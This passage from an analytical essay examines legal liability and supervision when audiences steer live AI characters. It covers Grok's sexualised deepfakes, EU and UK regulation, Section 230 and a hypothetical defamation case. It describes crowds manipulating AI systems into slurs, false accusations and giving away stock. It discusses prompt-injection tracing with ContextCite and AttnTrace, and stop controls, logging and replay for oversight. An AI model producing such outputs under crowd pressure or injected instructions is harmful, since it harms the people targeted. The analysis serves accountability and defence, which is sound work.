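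Hu and Freeman argue that creators bear the consequences of behaviour they often can't fully control, which is close to Elish's idea. In their most serious example, a viewer wrote that Vedal had received death threats from someone upset by the character. No lapse in moderation could justify such threats. But Vedal is more than a bystander who absorbs the blame, because he designed the persona, chooses its filters and earns money from the show. Some viewers also complain that he has "maximized" the character for content. It is fair to ask him to explain a cruel joke that his filters let through and to try to prevent another.

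## Who is liable in law?

Neuro-sama's fans can blame both Vedal and the chat for the same cruel joke. But a court can act only against a defendant who broke a particular rule, and only for the kinds of harm that rule covers.

Different legal proceedings also require proof of different things. A regulator can fine a company for weak precautions without deciding who wrote the offending words. A court hearing a defamation claim has to decide who published them, and a criminal court usually has to establish what a particular person intended. The wave of sexualised images that Grok made on X led to regulatory, civil and criminal proceedings, most of which were still open in early December 2026.

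### The regulators' cases against X

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026 under the Online Safety Act 2023. The Act requires platforms to assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content, take proportionate measures to prevent this, and remove such content quickly once they know about it. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) gives the maximum fine as £18 million or 10 percent of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, a court can order internet providers to block a site.

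Ofcom is investigating X as a platform, not xAI as a developer, because of how the Act treats chatbots. The Act covers search services, services that publish pornography, and services where users encounter one another's content. In February, Ofcom (2026) explained that it could not investigate illegal images people created in Grok's separate app, because a private exchange with a chatbot often falls outside all three categories. The Act did apply when Grok posted an image in a public thread, because other users could see it. The presence of an audience can therefore determine whether the regulator has a case under British law. A character streaming on Twitch would presumably be covered too.

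In October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content. It had found that accounts without age checks could sometimes reach pornography on X, but X fixed the problem and Ofcom set that part aside without making a formal finding. Ofcom was still gathering evidence on the rest, according to its own page on the case. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), published the day that page was updated, made a ruling sound closer than it was by reporting that the case had moved into a phase in which Ofcom would decide whether X had met its duties. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to think X broke the law, it must issue a provisional notice and let X respond before making a final decision.

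Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), opened a separate investigation in February. It covers both X and xAI, and both the development and deployment of Grok, so the ICO can examine decisions that Ofcom cannot.

The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December, according to Vergnolle (2026) in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. X had filed three annual risk reports by then, and Vergnolle found that none assessed Grok. In one report, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread on the platform as a "low risk item".

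Vergnolle argues that Grok's legal and technical ties to X make it either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed its risks. If the Commission agrees, a platform won't be able to leave a built-in chatbot out of its risk report and then claim it didn't foresee what users would do with it. This is one researcher's reading, from a forthcoming study, and the Commission may disagree.

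French prosecutors are pursuing a criminal case. They suspect that Musk encouraged the deepfake controversy to inflate X's value, according to a March report in Le Monde that Vergnolle cites. If they could prove it, the crowd's requests would look more like the use the product's owner wanted than like misuse.

### The EU ban on undressing tools

On 2 December 2026 the EU began applying a ban on AI systems that make intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban amends the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and directly addresses the defence that users misused the product.

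The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets different duties for providers and deployers. A provider is, roughly, whoever develops an AI system or has it developed and offers it under their own name. A streamer who builds a character on a rented model may therefore count as one. Providers break the ban in two situations:

- They offer a system that is intended to make the banned material.
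- They offer a system that will foreseeably and reproducibly make it, without reasonable and adequate safeguards.

The safeguards must account for foreseeable misuse, including attempts to get round them, and the provider must correct misuse that it observes or that people report. A provider could still defend itself by showing that users found a trick nobody could have expected, but if the request was obvious, the fact that thousands of people typed it would not be a defence.

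A deployer, meaning someone who uses a system under their own authority, breaks the ban only by using it for the purpose of making such material. If viewers tricked a character into displaying a realistic nude of a politician, a streamer who only deployed the system would probably not have broken the ban, but one who also counts as its provider might have, if the safeguards were poor.

Euronews (2026) says the ban moves the main burden from individual users to the companies that build the models. It quotes Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, as saying "we cannot enforce human behaviour here". It also says the ban affects users who use AI to make such images. That may be too broad, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people using AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who asks Grok for an image to amuse friends may fall outside the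 ban, though ordinary criminal law can still apply.

The rule on adult images also leaves out some of the images behind the scandal that prompted it. It bans realistic depictions of intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, but not partial nudity where the intimate parts stay hidden. Many of the bikini edits that researchers counted in January would therefore fall outside the ban, however humiliating they were for the women pictured.

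According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, violators of the ban can be fined up to €35 million or, for a company, 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, and people can complain to them or go to court. The Commission is taking comments on its draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, so companies don't yet know exactly which safeguards it will consider adequate.

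### Minnesota's law and the question of who is speaking

Minnesota puts even more of the burden on companies. Its law against undressing tools took effect on 1 August 2026. A company faces a penalty of up to $500,000 per violation if people use its technology to "nudify" someone. All but one of the state's lawmakers voted for the law.

xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The US Justice Department supported the company. A federal court refused a temporary order on 31 July, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), and on 4 September it refused a longer one. Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*, quotes Judge Donovan Frank's account of the state's reasoning, which was that "curtailing user violations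 after harmful images are circulated is not enough". The judge left the constitutional question for later and decided only that the law should stay in force in the meantime.

The constitutional question matters whenever an audience steers an AI model. The law scholar Jeff Kosseff told MPR News (2026) that it is still unsettled who holds the free-speech rights when a person uses AI. It could be the company, the person who writes the prompt or the person who receives the result. If the output is the company's speech, the company gets constitutional protection when a state tries to ban it, but finds it harder to argue that the words are the user's when a victim sues.

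### Section 230

In January a woman brought a proposed class action against xAI in a federal court in California (Law360, *DOE v. X.AI Corp. et al*). In March three teenagers from Tennessee sued there too, alleging that Grok had turned photographs of them into abuse material. Their case could test the boundaries of Section 230, according to *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026). In late September a California judge refused to pause a proposed class action by women over Grok's deepfakes or move it to Texas (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*).

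Section 230 is a US law from 1996 that stops courts from treating a website, or a user of one, as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. If a viewer types a libel into a Twitch chat, the victim can sue the viewer but generally not Twitch. The protection doesn't cover content that the defendant helped to make, because the law defines a provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the content.

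When a user asks Grok to alter a photograph, xAI can argue that the user chose the photograph and the change. The victim can answer that xAI's system generated the entire image from the user's one-sentence request. The victim's reading of "in part" seems the better one.

The closest 2026 ruling, *Bouck v. Meta Platforms*, decided on 24 March, concerns advertisements. The plaintiffs alleged that fraudsters used Facebook ads to push up the price of Chinese shares before selling them, and that Meta's generative AI tools helped write and polish the ads. According to the law firm Finnegan, the court found a real dispute over whether the tools played a significant role in making the ads unlawful. If the evidence supported the allegations, it would be "enough to disrobe Meta of Section 230 immunity".

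On the same day, the same judge dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth*, about the same kind of fraud. The plaintiffs in *Suddeth* complained that Facebook's algorithms had spread the ads, and the judge held that Section 230 protects Facebook from that claim (*Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, Eric Goldman's blog, 2026). By this reasoning, a platform that recommends a clip of an abusive AI character would keep its protection, while a company whose model wrote the abuse might lose it.

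*Bouck* doesn't settle the matter for chatbots. The lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter stress that the court was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so it took the allegations as true and made no factual findings. The plaintiffs lost anyway, according to the post on Goldman's blog. *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, from the law firm Crowell, describes the lower courts' conclusions as varied. A 2024 ruling from the same district as *Bouck* let X keep its protection when it used generative AI to moderate posts, though removing other people's content is very different from writing new content.

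Even if Section 230 doesn't protect a defendant, a victim would still have to prove every part of an ordinary legal claim to win.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU also lets injured people claim compensation without proving carelessness. Directive 2024/2853 covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. Courts can presume some of these points if the maker withholds evidence or the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

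Suppose a company streams a robot bartender that takes requests from a live chat. Viewers talk it into throwing a glass, which cuts a guest's hand, and the guest's losses come to €40,000.

The directive makes it a poor defence for the company to say that the robot was safe when it left the factory and that the crowd taught it to throw things. A court deciding whether a product is defective has to consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features after release. A recital (an explanatory passage in the preamble) adds that a maker who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Matthias reached nearly the opposite conclusion about learning machines.

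Courts may disagree about whether a model with fixed weights "learns" when viewers fill its context. A model with persistent memory fits the wording better. But the guest may not need to argue that the model learns, because courts must also consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use, and hecklers are foreseeable at any show that takes requests from strangers.

The maker's control after the sale also matters. Normally a maker can escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market. It can't use this defence if the defect comes from software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety, and that cause was still within its control. Being able to supply updates counts as control. A company that runs its model on its own servers and can change it at any time will find it very hard to argue that the model was outside its control.

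Under the directive, a maker's liability to the victim does not shrink because a third party's act helped to cause the damage. Even if a court thought the viewers were 70 percent to blame for the thrown glass, the company would owe the guest the full €40,000 and would have to pursue the viewers separately under national law. If the guest had joined in the goading and was a quarter to blame, the court could reduce the sum to €30,000.

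This is a strict rule, but it applies to few of the harms that crowds have caused through AI models. The directive covers death and physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data. It excludes property that the victim used only for work, and data used for professional purposes. Only individuals can claim, not companies. Damage to reputation, invasion of privacy, discrimination and purely financial loss aren't grounds for a claim by themselves.

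The directive would therefore not cover Tay's insults or the money that traders lost on GOAT. The woman abused after the singing contest could claim only if the abuse left her with a recognised psychological condition. Even then, the company could argue that she was complaining about information, which the directive says is not a product. Lawyers are likely to argue early on about whether a chatbot's harmful sentence is mere information or the output of defective software.

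The Commission had also proposed a directive to make it easier to sue over AI on the basis of fault, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Victims whose harm falls outside the product rules have to rely on national law.

### Channel owners and the comments of others

Two well-known cases concern people who opened a page to the public and then faced legal action over what strangers wrote on it. The first is *Fairfax Media Publications v Voller*, which the High Court of Australia decided in 2021. Dylan Voller had been held in a youth detention centre, and his treatment there became national news. Several media companies posted stories about him on their Facebook pages. Readers added comments that he said were defamatory, and he sued the companies rather than the readers.

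The companies argued that they hadn't intended to publish the comments and didn't know about them. By five votes to two, the court held that they were publishers because they had encouraged and assisted the comments by creating public pages and posting stories that invited a response. Justice Steward, dissenting, would have held them responsible only for comments that their own posts had provoked. The court decided only this preliminary question and left any defences for later. Several Australian states have since created a defence for page owners who provide a way to complain and who act on complaints promptly.

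The second case, *Sanchez v France*, was criminal. Julien Sanchez, a National Front politician standing for parliament in 2011, posted about a rival on his public Facebook wall, and two people added hateful comments about Muslims. One commenter deleted his remarks within a day. Sanchez asked people to watch what they wrote but left the other comments up for about six weeks. French courts convicted him as well as the commenters, and his final fine was €3,000. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights held by 13 votes to 4 that the conviction had not violated his freedom of expression.

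Both rulings apply most directly to the chat beside a stream. An operator who invites comments in Australia may be their publisher as soon as they appear, and an operator in France who leaves hateful comments up risks prosecution. *Sanchez* is the weaker precedent outside France, because the European court decided only that a country may punish a host in such circumstances, not that it must. The court also gave weight to the fact that Sanchez was an experienced politician in an election campaign.

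The comparison is less exact for what the character says aloud, because in both Facebook cases somebody else wrote the words. A character's reply comes from a system the operator set up, in a persona the operator designed, so the operator is more involved in it than Fairfax was in its readers' comments. Justice Steward's test would often cover an operator too, since a persona that teases viewers provokes the viewers' replies.

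Timing helps the operator's case, because Sanchez had six weeks to delete a comment and a streamer can't take back a slur once it has been said live. A court that followed the reasoning in *Sanchez* would probably pay more attention to what the streamer did next, such as whether they muted the character, deleted the recording or carried on because the audience was growing.

American law on the chat column is nearly the opposite. Section 230 protects users as well as websites from liability for what other people post, so a US court would probably have dismissed Voller's claim. The statute is much less likely to protect an operator from a claim about the character's own words.

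Twitch can enforce its own rules without waiting for a court, and many streamers are more likely to face a two-week suspension than a lawsuit. In its community guidelines, Twitch has long described streamers as leaders of the communities they create, and it asks them to make a good-faith effort to stop their followers from harassing others. It also treated an AI character's words as the channel's conduct when it suspended Neuro-sama and *Nothing, Forever*.

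### Members of the audience

X's Safety account warned at the start of January 2026 that people who prompt Grok for illegal content will face the same consequences as people who upload it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). X can apply that rule to accounts on its platform, but whether the police and the courts will do the same depends on the country and the offence.

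In Britain the statement is now close to the law. Sharing an intimate image of someone without their consent, including an AI-generated one, was already a crime. Since 6 February 2026, as Ofcom pointed out, it has also been a crime to create such an image or request its creation. A person who asks Grok for one can't use the fact that Grok made it as a defence. An EU directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise producing and publicly sharing sexual deepfakes by June 2027.

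In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Someone who tagged Grok to request such an image might argue that Grok published it. That argument is weak because the person chose to ask where the reply would be public, but a prosecutor would have to rebut it.

The police have arrested people for using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026). In a court filing that Techdirt quotes, xAI said that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the US centre that collects them, leading to at least 244 arrests. That is about one arrest for every 300 reports, though several reports can concern one person and investigations take time.

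The filing came from a lawsuit that xAI brought in July against one of its users. xAI's terms of service contain an indemnity clause, under which a user promises to cover the company's losses if their misuse gets it sued. The company alleges that the man made abuse images with Grok, and it wants him to pay what his victims' lawsuits cost it. Mike Masnick of Techdirt objects that xAI is suing someone for using the tool in a way it had enabled and Musk had joked about.

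Victims never agreed to xAI's terms, so they can still sue the company despite the indemnity clause. The clause only lets xAI recover what it pays them from the user, if the user has money. It would work badly against a crowd, because recovering $1 million from 10,000 viewers would mean collecting $100 from each, which wouldn't cover the cost of finding them.

All of these cases involve individuals who made their own requests. When people act together, courts use rules on joint wrongdoers. In a 1948 California case, *Summers v. Tice*, two hunters carelessly fired in the direction of a third, and nobody could tell whose shot had hit him in the eye. The court held both liable unless one could prove that the shot wasn't his. American courts can also hold people liable for a wrong that someone else commits as part of a plan they shared, or with substantial help they knowingly gave.

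The German Civil Code is more explicit. If several people commit a wrong together, each is responsible for the damage. Each is also responsible if nobody can find out which of the people involved caused it. People who incite or assist a wrong count as participants. The victim can demand the whole sum from any one of those responsible, who then has to recover their shares from the others.

These rules lead to roughly the same result as Kutz's account of complicity. Viewers who agreed on a plan can't escape liability by showing that the software skipped their messages. But if viewers typed similar messages only by coincidence, a claimant would have to show what each of them did wrong.

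### A defamation case in two legal systems

Suppose a streamer in Berlin runs an AI character on Twitch, using a model rented from a large developer. In a private group, 40 viewers agree to make the character accuse Anna, the treasurer of a local charity, of stealing its money. They know the accusation is false. They flood the chat with an invented news story, and while the streamer is asleep, the character tells 3,000 people that Anna is a thief. The software saves the claim to memory. The streamer wakes up, sees the complaints, and leaves the recording online for two days. Anna loses her job and €20,000 in pay.

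The EU has no general law of defamation, so Anna would rely mainly on German law. She could demand that the streamer delete the recording and stop the character from repeating the claim, without having to show that the streamer was careless. A Hamburg court took a similar approach in September 2025, when it issued a preliminary injunction against xAI over a false statement by Grok about the funding of the campaign group Campact. It treated the post as xAI's own statement. But xAI was both developer and operator, so the ruling is a better guide to the streamer's position than to that of a developer that doesn't operate the model.

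Anna would have to show fault to recover her €20,000. Leaving the character unattended might be enough, and leaving the recording up after the complaints very probably would be. She could also use EU data protection law to have the false claim erased from the character's memory. The product liability directive wouldn't help, because pay lost through a damaged reputation is a financial loss and not one of the harms it covers.

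It would be harder to hold the developer liable. It supplied a general model, chose neither the persona nor the hours the model ran unattended, and may never have heard of Anna. Her case against the developer would be stronger if she told it about the false claim and its model kept repeating the claim elsewhere. The Digital Services Act would protect Twitch from liability if it didn't know about the illegal recording, or removed it promptly after finding out. If Anna's notice was clear and Twitch ignored it for weeks, Twitch could lose that protection.

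The 40 viewers are the easiest to hold liable. They planned the accusation, so each would owe Anna the full €20,000 under the rule on joint wrongdoers. If one viewer paid her in full and a court divided the sum equally among them, that viewer could try to recover €500 from each of the others.

If everyone were in the United States, Anna would sue under state law. As a private person, she would generally have to prove that the character made a false factual claim about her to other people, that the defendant was at least negligent, and that the claim harmed her. If she were a public figure, she would have to prove that the defendant knew the claim was false or recklessly ignored the likelihood that it was. A streamer who was asleep would have a good defence on that point, because courts look at what people knew, but the viewers who invented the story would have none.

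The streamer would argue that nobody takes a cartoon seriously. A similar argument helped OpenAI in May 2025, when a Georgia court rejected a claim by the radio host Mark Walters, who ChatGPT had falsely said was accused of embezzlement. The court relied partly on OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and the journalist who received the answer hadn't believed it. Anna's case is stronger because thousands of people heard the accusation, the fake news story made it more credible, and her employer acted on it.

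Section 230 would protect Twitch, and in most US courts it would do so even if Twitch ignored Anna's complaint. The streamer and the developer would probably claim the same protection, arguing that the viewers supplied the accusation. A court might agree if the character read out a viewer's message word for word. If the character wrote its own version and added details, *Bouck* suggests the streamer and developer might lose the protection, but no appeals court has confirmed this for a chatbot.

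Section 230 doesn't protect the viewers from claims about their own words. Each libel they typed into the chat is a publication. Someone who starts a false story can also be liable when others predictably repeat it, and the viewers' whole purpose was to have theirs repeated. How much each viewer would have to pay depends on the state, because some states make every joint wrongdoer liable for the full amount and others limit each to a share.

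| | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Streamer | Must remove the claim, and probably pay for leaving it up | Probably liable if negligent, unless Section 230 applies |
| Developer | Hard to reach unless it ignores a clear warning | Uncertain, and negligence would be hard to prove |
| Twitch | Protected until it knows and fails to act | Protected, usually even after a complaint |
| The 40 viewers | Each liable for the whole loss | Liable for their own words and probably for the repetition |
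| Viewers who only watched | Not liable | Not liable |

In both countries Anna has the strongest claim against the viewers, but they would also be the hardest to sue. She knows the streamer's name and Twitch's address, but she knows the viewers only by 40 usernames, some of which may belong to the same person or to teenagers abroad. She would have to persuade a court to order Twitch to identify them, and she would need the messages from their private group to prove the plan. Without those messages, each viewer could say they had read the fake story in the chat and believed it.

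## How can a live system be supervised and its faults traced?

Anna would have a much easier case if the streamer could show which messages were in the model's context when the character called her a thief. She wouldn't need a case if a supervisor had muted the character in time. An operator might hope to avoid both supervision and record-keeping by testing the character thoroughly beforehand.

### Testing before release

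If an operator sends a character 10,000 test messages and none of the replies contains a slur, the operator can be 95 percent confident, by a standard statistical rule, that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. But a character that answers three messages a minute around the clock sends 30,240 replies a week, so after a perfect test it could still produce about nine slurs a week.

That estimate also assumes that viewers will send the same kinds of messages as the testers, but viewers adapt their messages to the character's earlier answers. They drop what failed and reword what nearly worked, so they reach the model's weak spots far more often than a fixed list of test messages would.

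Testers also can try only a tiny fraction of the possible contexts. Even if there were only ten kinds of message, a context with room for 80 exchanges could fill up in 10^80 different ways. Testers will probably try few that resemble the sixth hour of heckling. Microsoft ran stress tests and user studies before it released Tay. The Wall Street Journal's vending agent kept to its rules with a handful of customers, then gave away its stock once nearly 70 had access.

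Testing is still worth doing, because it can catch failures that any viewer could set off, such as Tay's repeat function. A closed rehearsal would catch more. If the operator invites a few dozen people to break the character and lets them see one another's attempts, they will react to each other much as an audience does. But a rehearsal that lasts one evening can miss failures that the public finds over months of trying.

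### Supervision during a stream

Human moderators can watch the chat, the character or both. One streamer with more than 75,000 followers told Design Observer that at least five people have to check the work of Twitch's automatic chat filter, which blocks harmless messages because it lacks context. Moderators don't guarantee safety, though. Hackaday reported that Neuro-sama already had a team of them when Twitch suspended the channel in January 2023.

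A spoken slur lasts less than a second, but a moderator might need three seconds to hear it, decide and press a button. A stop control can therefore only prevent what comes after the first slur.

The operator can use a broadcast delay, sending the stream to viewers three seconds late so that a moderator watching it live can cut anything they catch before it airs. The delay only helps if someone is watching the live version.

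With an AI character, the moderator can often do better by reading, because the software has each reply as text before converting it to speech. A 30-word reply takes about 12 seconds to say at an ordinary pace and about 8 to read. At three replies a minute, one moderator could approve every reply and spend less than half of each minute reading. Viewers would wait a few seconds longer, which would hurt quick banter but hardly matter to someone whose message was very unlikely to be selected.

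Faster systems need more people to check their output. Checking Tay's tweets before they appeared would have taken about 17 people. Grok made 4.6 million images in 11 days, or about 290 a minute. At three seconds an image, 15 people at a time could have looked at all of them. Busy hours would have needed more people, and covering every shift would have required a much larger staff, but X could have afforded it. The operator also decides how fast the system runs, so speed is a weak excuse for not checking its output.

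A stop control should mute the voice and stop the software from reading chat, writing to memory and using tools. It should also clear the context. If the hostile messages stay there, the character may carry on in the same way when the sound returns. The control should save a copy of the context first, because it is the best evidence of what went wrong. Several trusted people need access to the control, because the owner may be asleep.

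The informal guideline that a human host should be present about 30 percent of the time is a weak safeguard. The streamer who described it to Design Observer said that for the other 70 percent "it can just run free". On a stream that never stops, that leaves nearly 17 hours a day unattended. If the model replies three times a minute and one reply in 10,000 contains a slur, there is about an 88 percent chance of at least one slur during the unattended hours each week. A group planning a raid can also wait for the host to leave. It would be safer to make the model stop taking messages whenever no moderator is on duty, for example by pausing the stream unless someone presses a button every ten minutes.

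### What to record

A recording of the stream shows what the character said, but not what the model had in its context or why the software chose those messages. To investigate a bad reply, someone needs:

- the exact context, including the system prompt, any retrieved posts and the order of the messages
- the selection rule, with the messages it skipped, which can show whether a group flooded the chat
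- every write to persistent memory, with its time and the messages that led to it
- the model version, since a developer may replace a rented model without the streamer noticing
- the random settings, such as the temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens, and the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator

None of this takes much storage. A context of 8,000 tokens is about 32 kilobytes of text, so saving the full context for each of 30,240 replies a week would take about a gigabyte.

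*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) also calls for records of the tools an agent used and any written reasoning it produced before acting. Developers and deployers would keep these records and give them to investigators on request. The paper separates faults in a system's design from conditions in its environment, though one incident can involve both. If a malicious web page tricks an agent into leaking data, both the page and the software that failed to screen it contributed to the leak. A log of only the viewers' messages would make almost any failure look like the audience's fault.

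### Replay with one message removed

With a complete log, an investigator can load the recorded context, delete one viewer's message and run the model again. If the insult disappears, the message probably contributed to it.

One run proves little because the model's output is partly random. Suppose the insult appears in 70 percent of runs with the full context and 60 percent of runs with the message removed. With 100 runs of each, the margin of error on the difference is about 13 percentage points, so the investigator couldn't distinguish a 10-point effect from chance. With 1,000 runs of each, the margin falls to about 4 points.

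Fixing the random settings doesn't always make a replay match the original. Shah (2026) explains in *Causal Agent Replay* that a model on a provider's servers can vary even at temperature 0, because the number of requests the server processes together can slightly change the rounding. Shah found that a model running alone on a local machine with a fixed seed repeated exactly. For hosted models, *Causal Agent Replay* measures how often the replay matches the original and reports a range of outcomes. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) likewise treats a logged seed as useful, but not as a guarantee of an exact repeat.

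Randomness can also come from the software around the model. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, re-ran the recorded code from 71 failed attempts by agents in a simulated set of apps. When they restored the declared settings, 42 runs matched the originals. When they also reset the random-number generator before each interaction, 68 did. The gap of 26 shrank to four when they ignored printed output and compared only the databases and test results. On a stream, software that picks messages at random could also make a replay differ from the original.

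An audience is harder to replay than software. Suppose a viewer persuaded a character to call itself Captain an hour ago. If an investigator deletes that message, the transcript still contains dozens of replies in which the character uses the name. The investigator could delete those too and let the model write new ones, but viewers wrote their later messages in reaction to the old replies, and nobody can know what they would have typed instead. Replay is therefore most reliable for a single reply and becomes more speculative the further back the investigator goes.

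### ContextCite and its successors

Deleting messages one at a time is slow and can miss messages that work together. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, delete many pieces of the context at once. Their method has four steps:

1. Split the context into pieces, usually sentences.
2. Make at least 32 altered copies, each leaving out about half the pieces at random.
3. For each copy, calculate how likely the model would have been to write the original reply.
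4. Fit a formula that predicts this probability from the pieces that were present.

If p is the probability of the original reply, the formula is

log(p/(1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here v₁ is 1 if the first piece was present and 0 if it wasn't, w₁ is the first piece's score, and b is a constant. The fitting procedure pushes most scores to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few pieces. This is why 32 copies can be enough for a context of 98 sentences. Attributing a reply this way takes about 32 times as much computation as generating it, though the runs can happen in parallel.

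Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested whether ContextCite could find a malicious instruction hidden in a longer text. They report that it ranked the instruction first more than 95 percent of the time. Its success varied between tests, from 90 of 91 cases with one model and attack to 90 percent and 85 percent in two others, each with only about 20 examples. Each case involved a single instruction planted in a document, which is much easier to find than the messages that led to a response in a chat where hundreds of people type similar things.

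Live chats normally contain repeated information and indirect influence, and both can cause problems for the method Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose. They expect their formula to work poorly when many pieces contain the same information, since the reply might change only if all of them were removed. They also warn that the method can miss the influence of a message that shaped an earlier statement, which then shaped the next one.

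Later work has made progress on each problem. In *AttnTrace*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) use attention weights, which are numbers inside a model that indicate how much it draws on each earlier token. When several texts lead the model towards the same reply, attention spreads among them and each looks less important, so AttnTrace repeats the measurement on random subsets of the context. In one test, the researchers planted the same instruction five times in contexts averaging about 11,000 words and had each method pick five suspect passages.

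| Method | Picks that contained the instruction | Seconds per reply |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one passage at a time | 17% | 192 |
| Trying each passage alone | 94% | 4 |
| ContextCite | 72% | 411 |
| AttnTrace | 99% | 22 |

AttnTrace needs access to a model's internal numbers, which companies don't share for their closed models, so Wang and colleagues used a small open model as a stand-in. In a test with three planted instructions, removing the five passages it picked cut the attack's success rate on GPT-5 from 60 percent to zero. A streamer who rents a closed model could therefore do some tracing without the developer's help.

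*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) describes a method that learns which attention weights are reliable. Its results are comparable to those of repeated deletion, and it is several times more efficient. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces indirect influence using only the transcript. It links a statement to the earlier replies it drew on, then traces those replies back until it reaches a user's message or a tool's output.

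Tracing is still far too unreliable to settle who is at fault. In *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026), the best system identified the source of an agent's action 64.5 percent of the time, compared with 60.4 percent for the strongest general-purpose model.

### Three messages when two would do

Even a perfect tracing method leaves open how to divide a result among several causes. Suppose three viewers each send a message urging a character to insult someone, and all three messages are in the model's context when it produces the insult. Any two of them would have been enough, but one alone would not. For simplicity, assume the model always responds the same way to the same input.

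Removing any one message changes nothing, because the other two are enough to cause the insult. The removal method therefore gives each message a share of zero, although the three together caused the insult. This is overdetermination, which also lets each viewer say their message made no difference. Trying each message alone, which worked well in Wang and colleagues' test, also gives zero here.

Under the Shapley value, a method from game theory, each message's share of the credit is the fraction of possible orders in which its arrival produces the insult. Three messages can arrive one at a time in six orders. Any two are enough to produce the insult, so the second to arrive always triggers it. Each message comes second in two of the six orders, so each gets one third of the credit.

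*MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) explains why people regard this division, the Shapley value, as fair. It is the only rule that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the whole result, causes that contribute equally get equal shares, and a cause that never makes a difference gets nothing. A cause's share of two results combined equals the sum of its shares of each.

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, use a different measure. They count the smallest number of other changes, N, that would make a cause decisive, and define its degree of responsibility as

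1/(N + 1)

The first message becomes decisive only if one of the others is removed, so N is 1 and the first message gets one half. The same is true of the other two.

| | Each message's share | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Simple removal | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 1 |
| Chockler and Halpern | 1/2 | 3/2 |

The numbers differ because the methods measure different things. Simple removal tests whether the insult depended on a message when everything else stayed the same. The Shapley value divides one insult among its causes. Chockler and Halpern measure how close each message was to being decisive, and suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. Their method doesn't divide the insult among the messages, so its values don't have to add up to one.

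The difference grows with the size of the crowd. If n people send equally effective messages and k of them are enough to produce the outcome, each message's Shapley value is 1/n, while Chockler and Halpern's measure gives it 1/(n − k + 1). In a vote where 500 people chose a slur and 300 votes were enough, each voter's share is 1/500 under the Shapley value and 1/201 under Chockler and Halpern's measure. If exactly 300 had voted for it, the Shapley value would give each voter 1/300, but Chockler and Halpern's measure would give each the full 1, much as Parfit credits each of the four rescuers with saving all hundred miners.

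Models rarely behave as neatly as the example. Suppose the chance of the insult is 0 percent with no messages, 10 percent with one, 60 percent with two and 70 percent with three. Removing any one of the three messages lowers the chance by 10 points, so simple removal accounts for only 30 of the 70 points. The Shapley value assigns all 70, or about 23 to each message.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires testing every combination of messages, and 80 messages have about 10^24 combinations, so investigators have to estimate the values from a sample of possible orders. Shah's estimates were very close to the right answer in a small artificial case with two interacting steps. In Wang and colleagues' larger test, only 68 percent of the passages picked using estimated Shapley values were correct, and each reply took 456 seconds.

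### From a causal share to a share of blame

The three messages have equal causal shares, but their senders may deserve very different degrees of blame. One might be an organiser who wanted to hurt the target, another a 13-year-old repeating a joke, and the third someone who misread the conversation. Chockler and Halpern say that their measure leaves out people's intentions and the other actions open to them, both of which matter morally.

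Chockler and Halpern offer a separate measure of blame that takes account of what a person knew. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows which. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. Each has a degree of blame of 1/10 because, as far as they knew, that was the chance that their shot would kill. Similarly, if twenty viewers type the same bait and the software picks one message at random, only that message causes the reply, but all twenty viewers have a degree of blame of 1/20. The measure can also account for what a person should have known, so ignorance due to carelessness needn't be an excuse.

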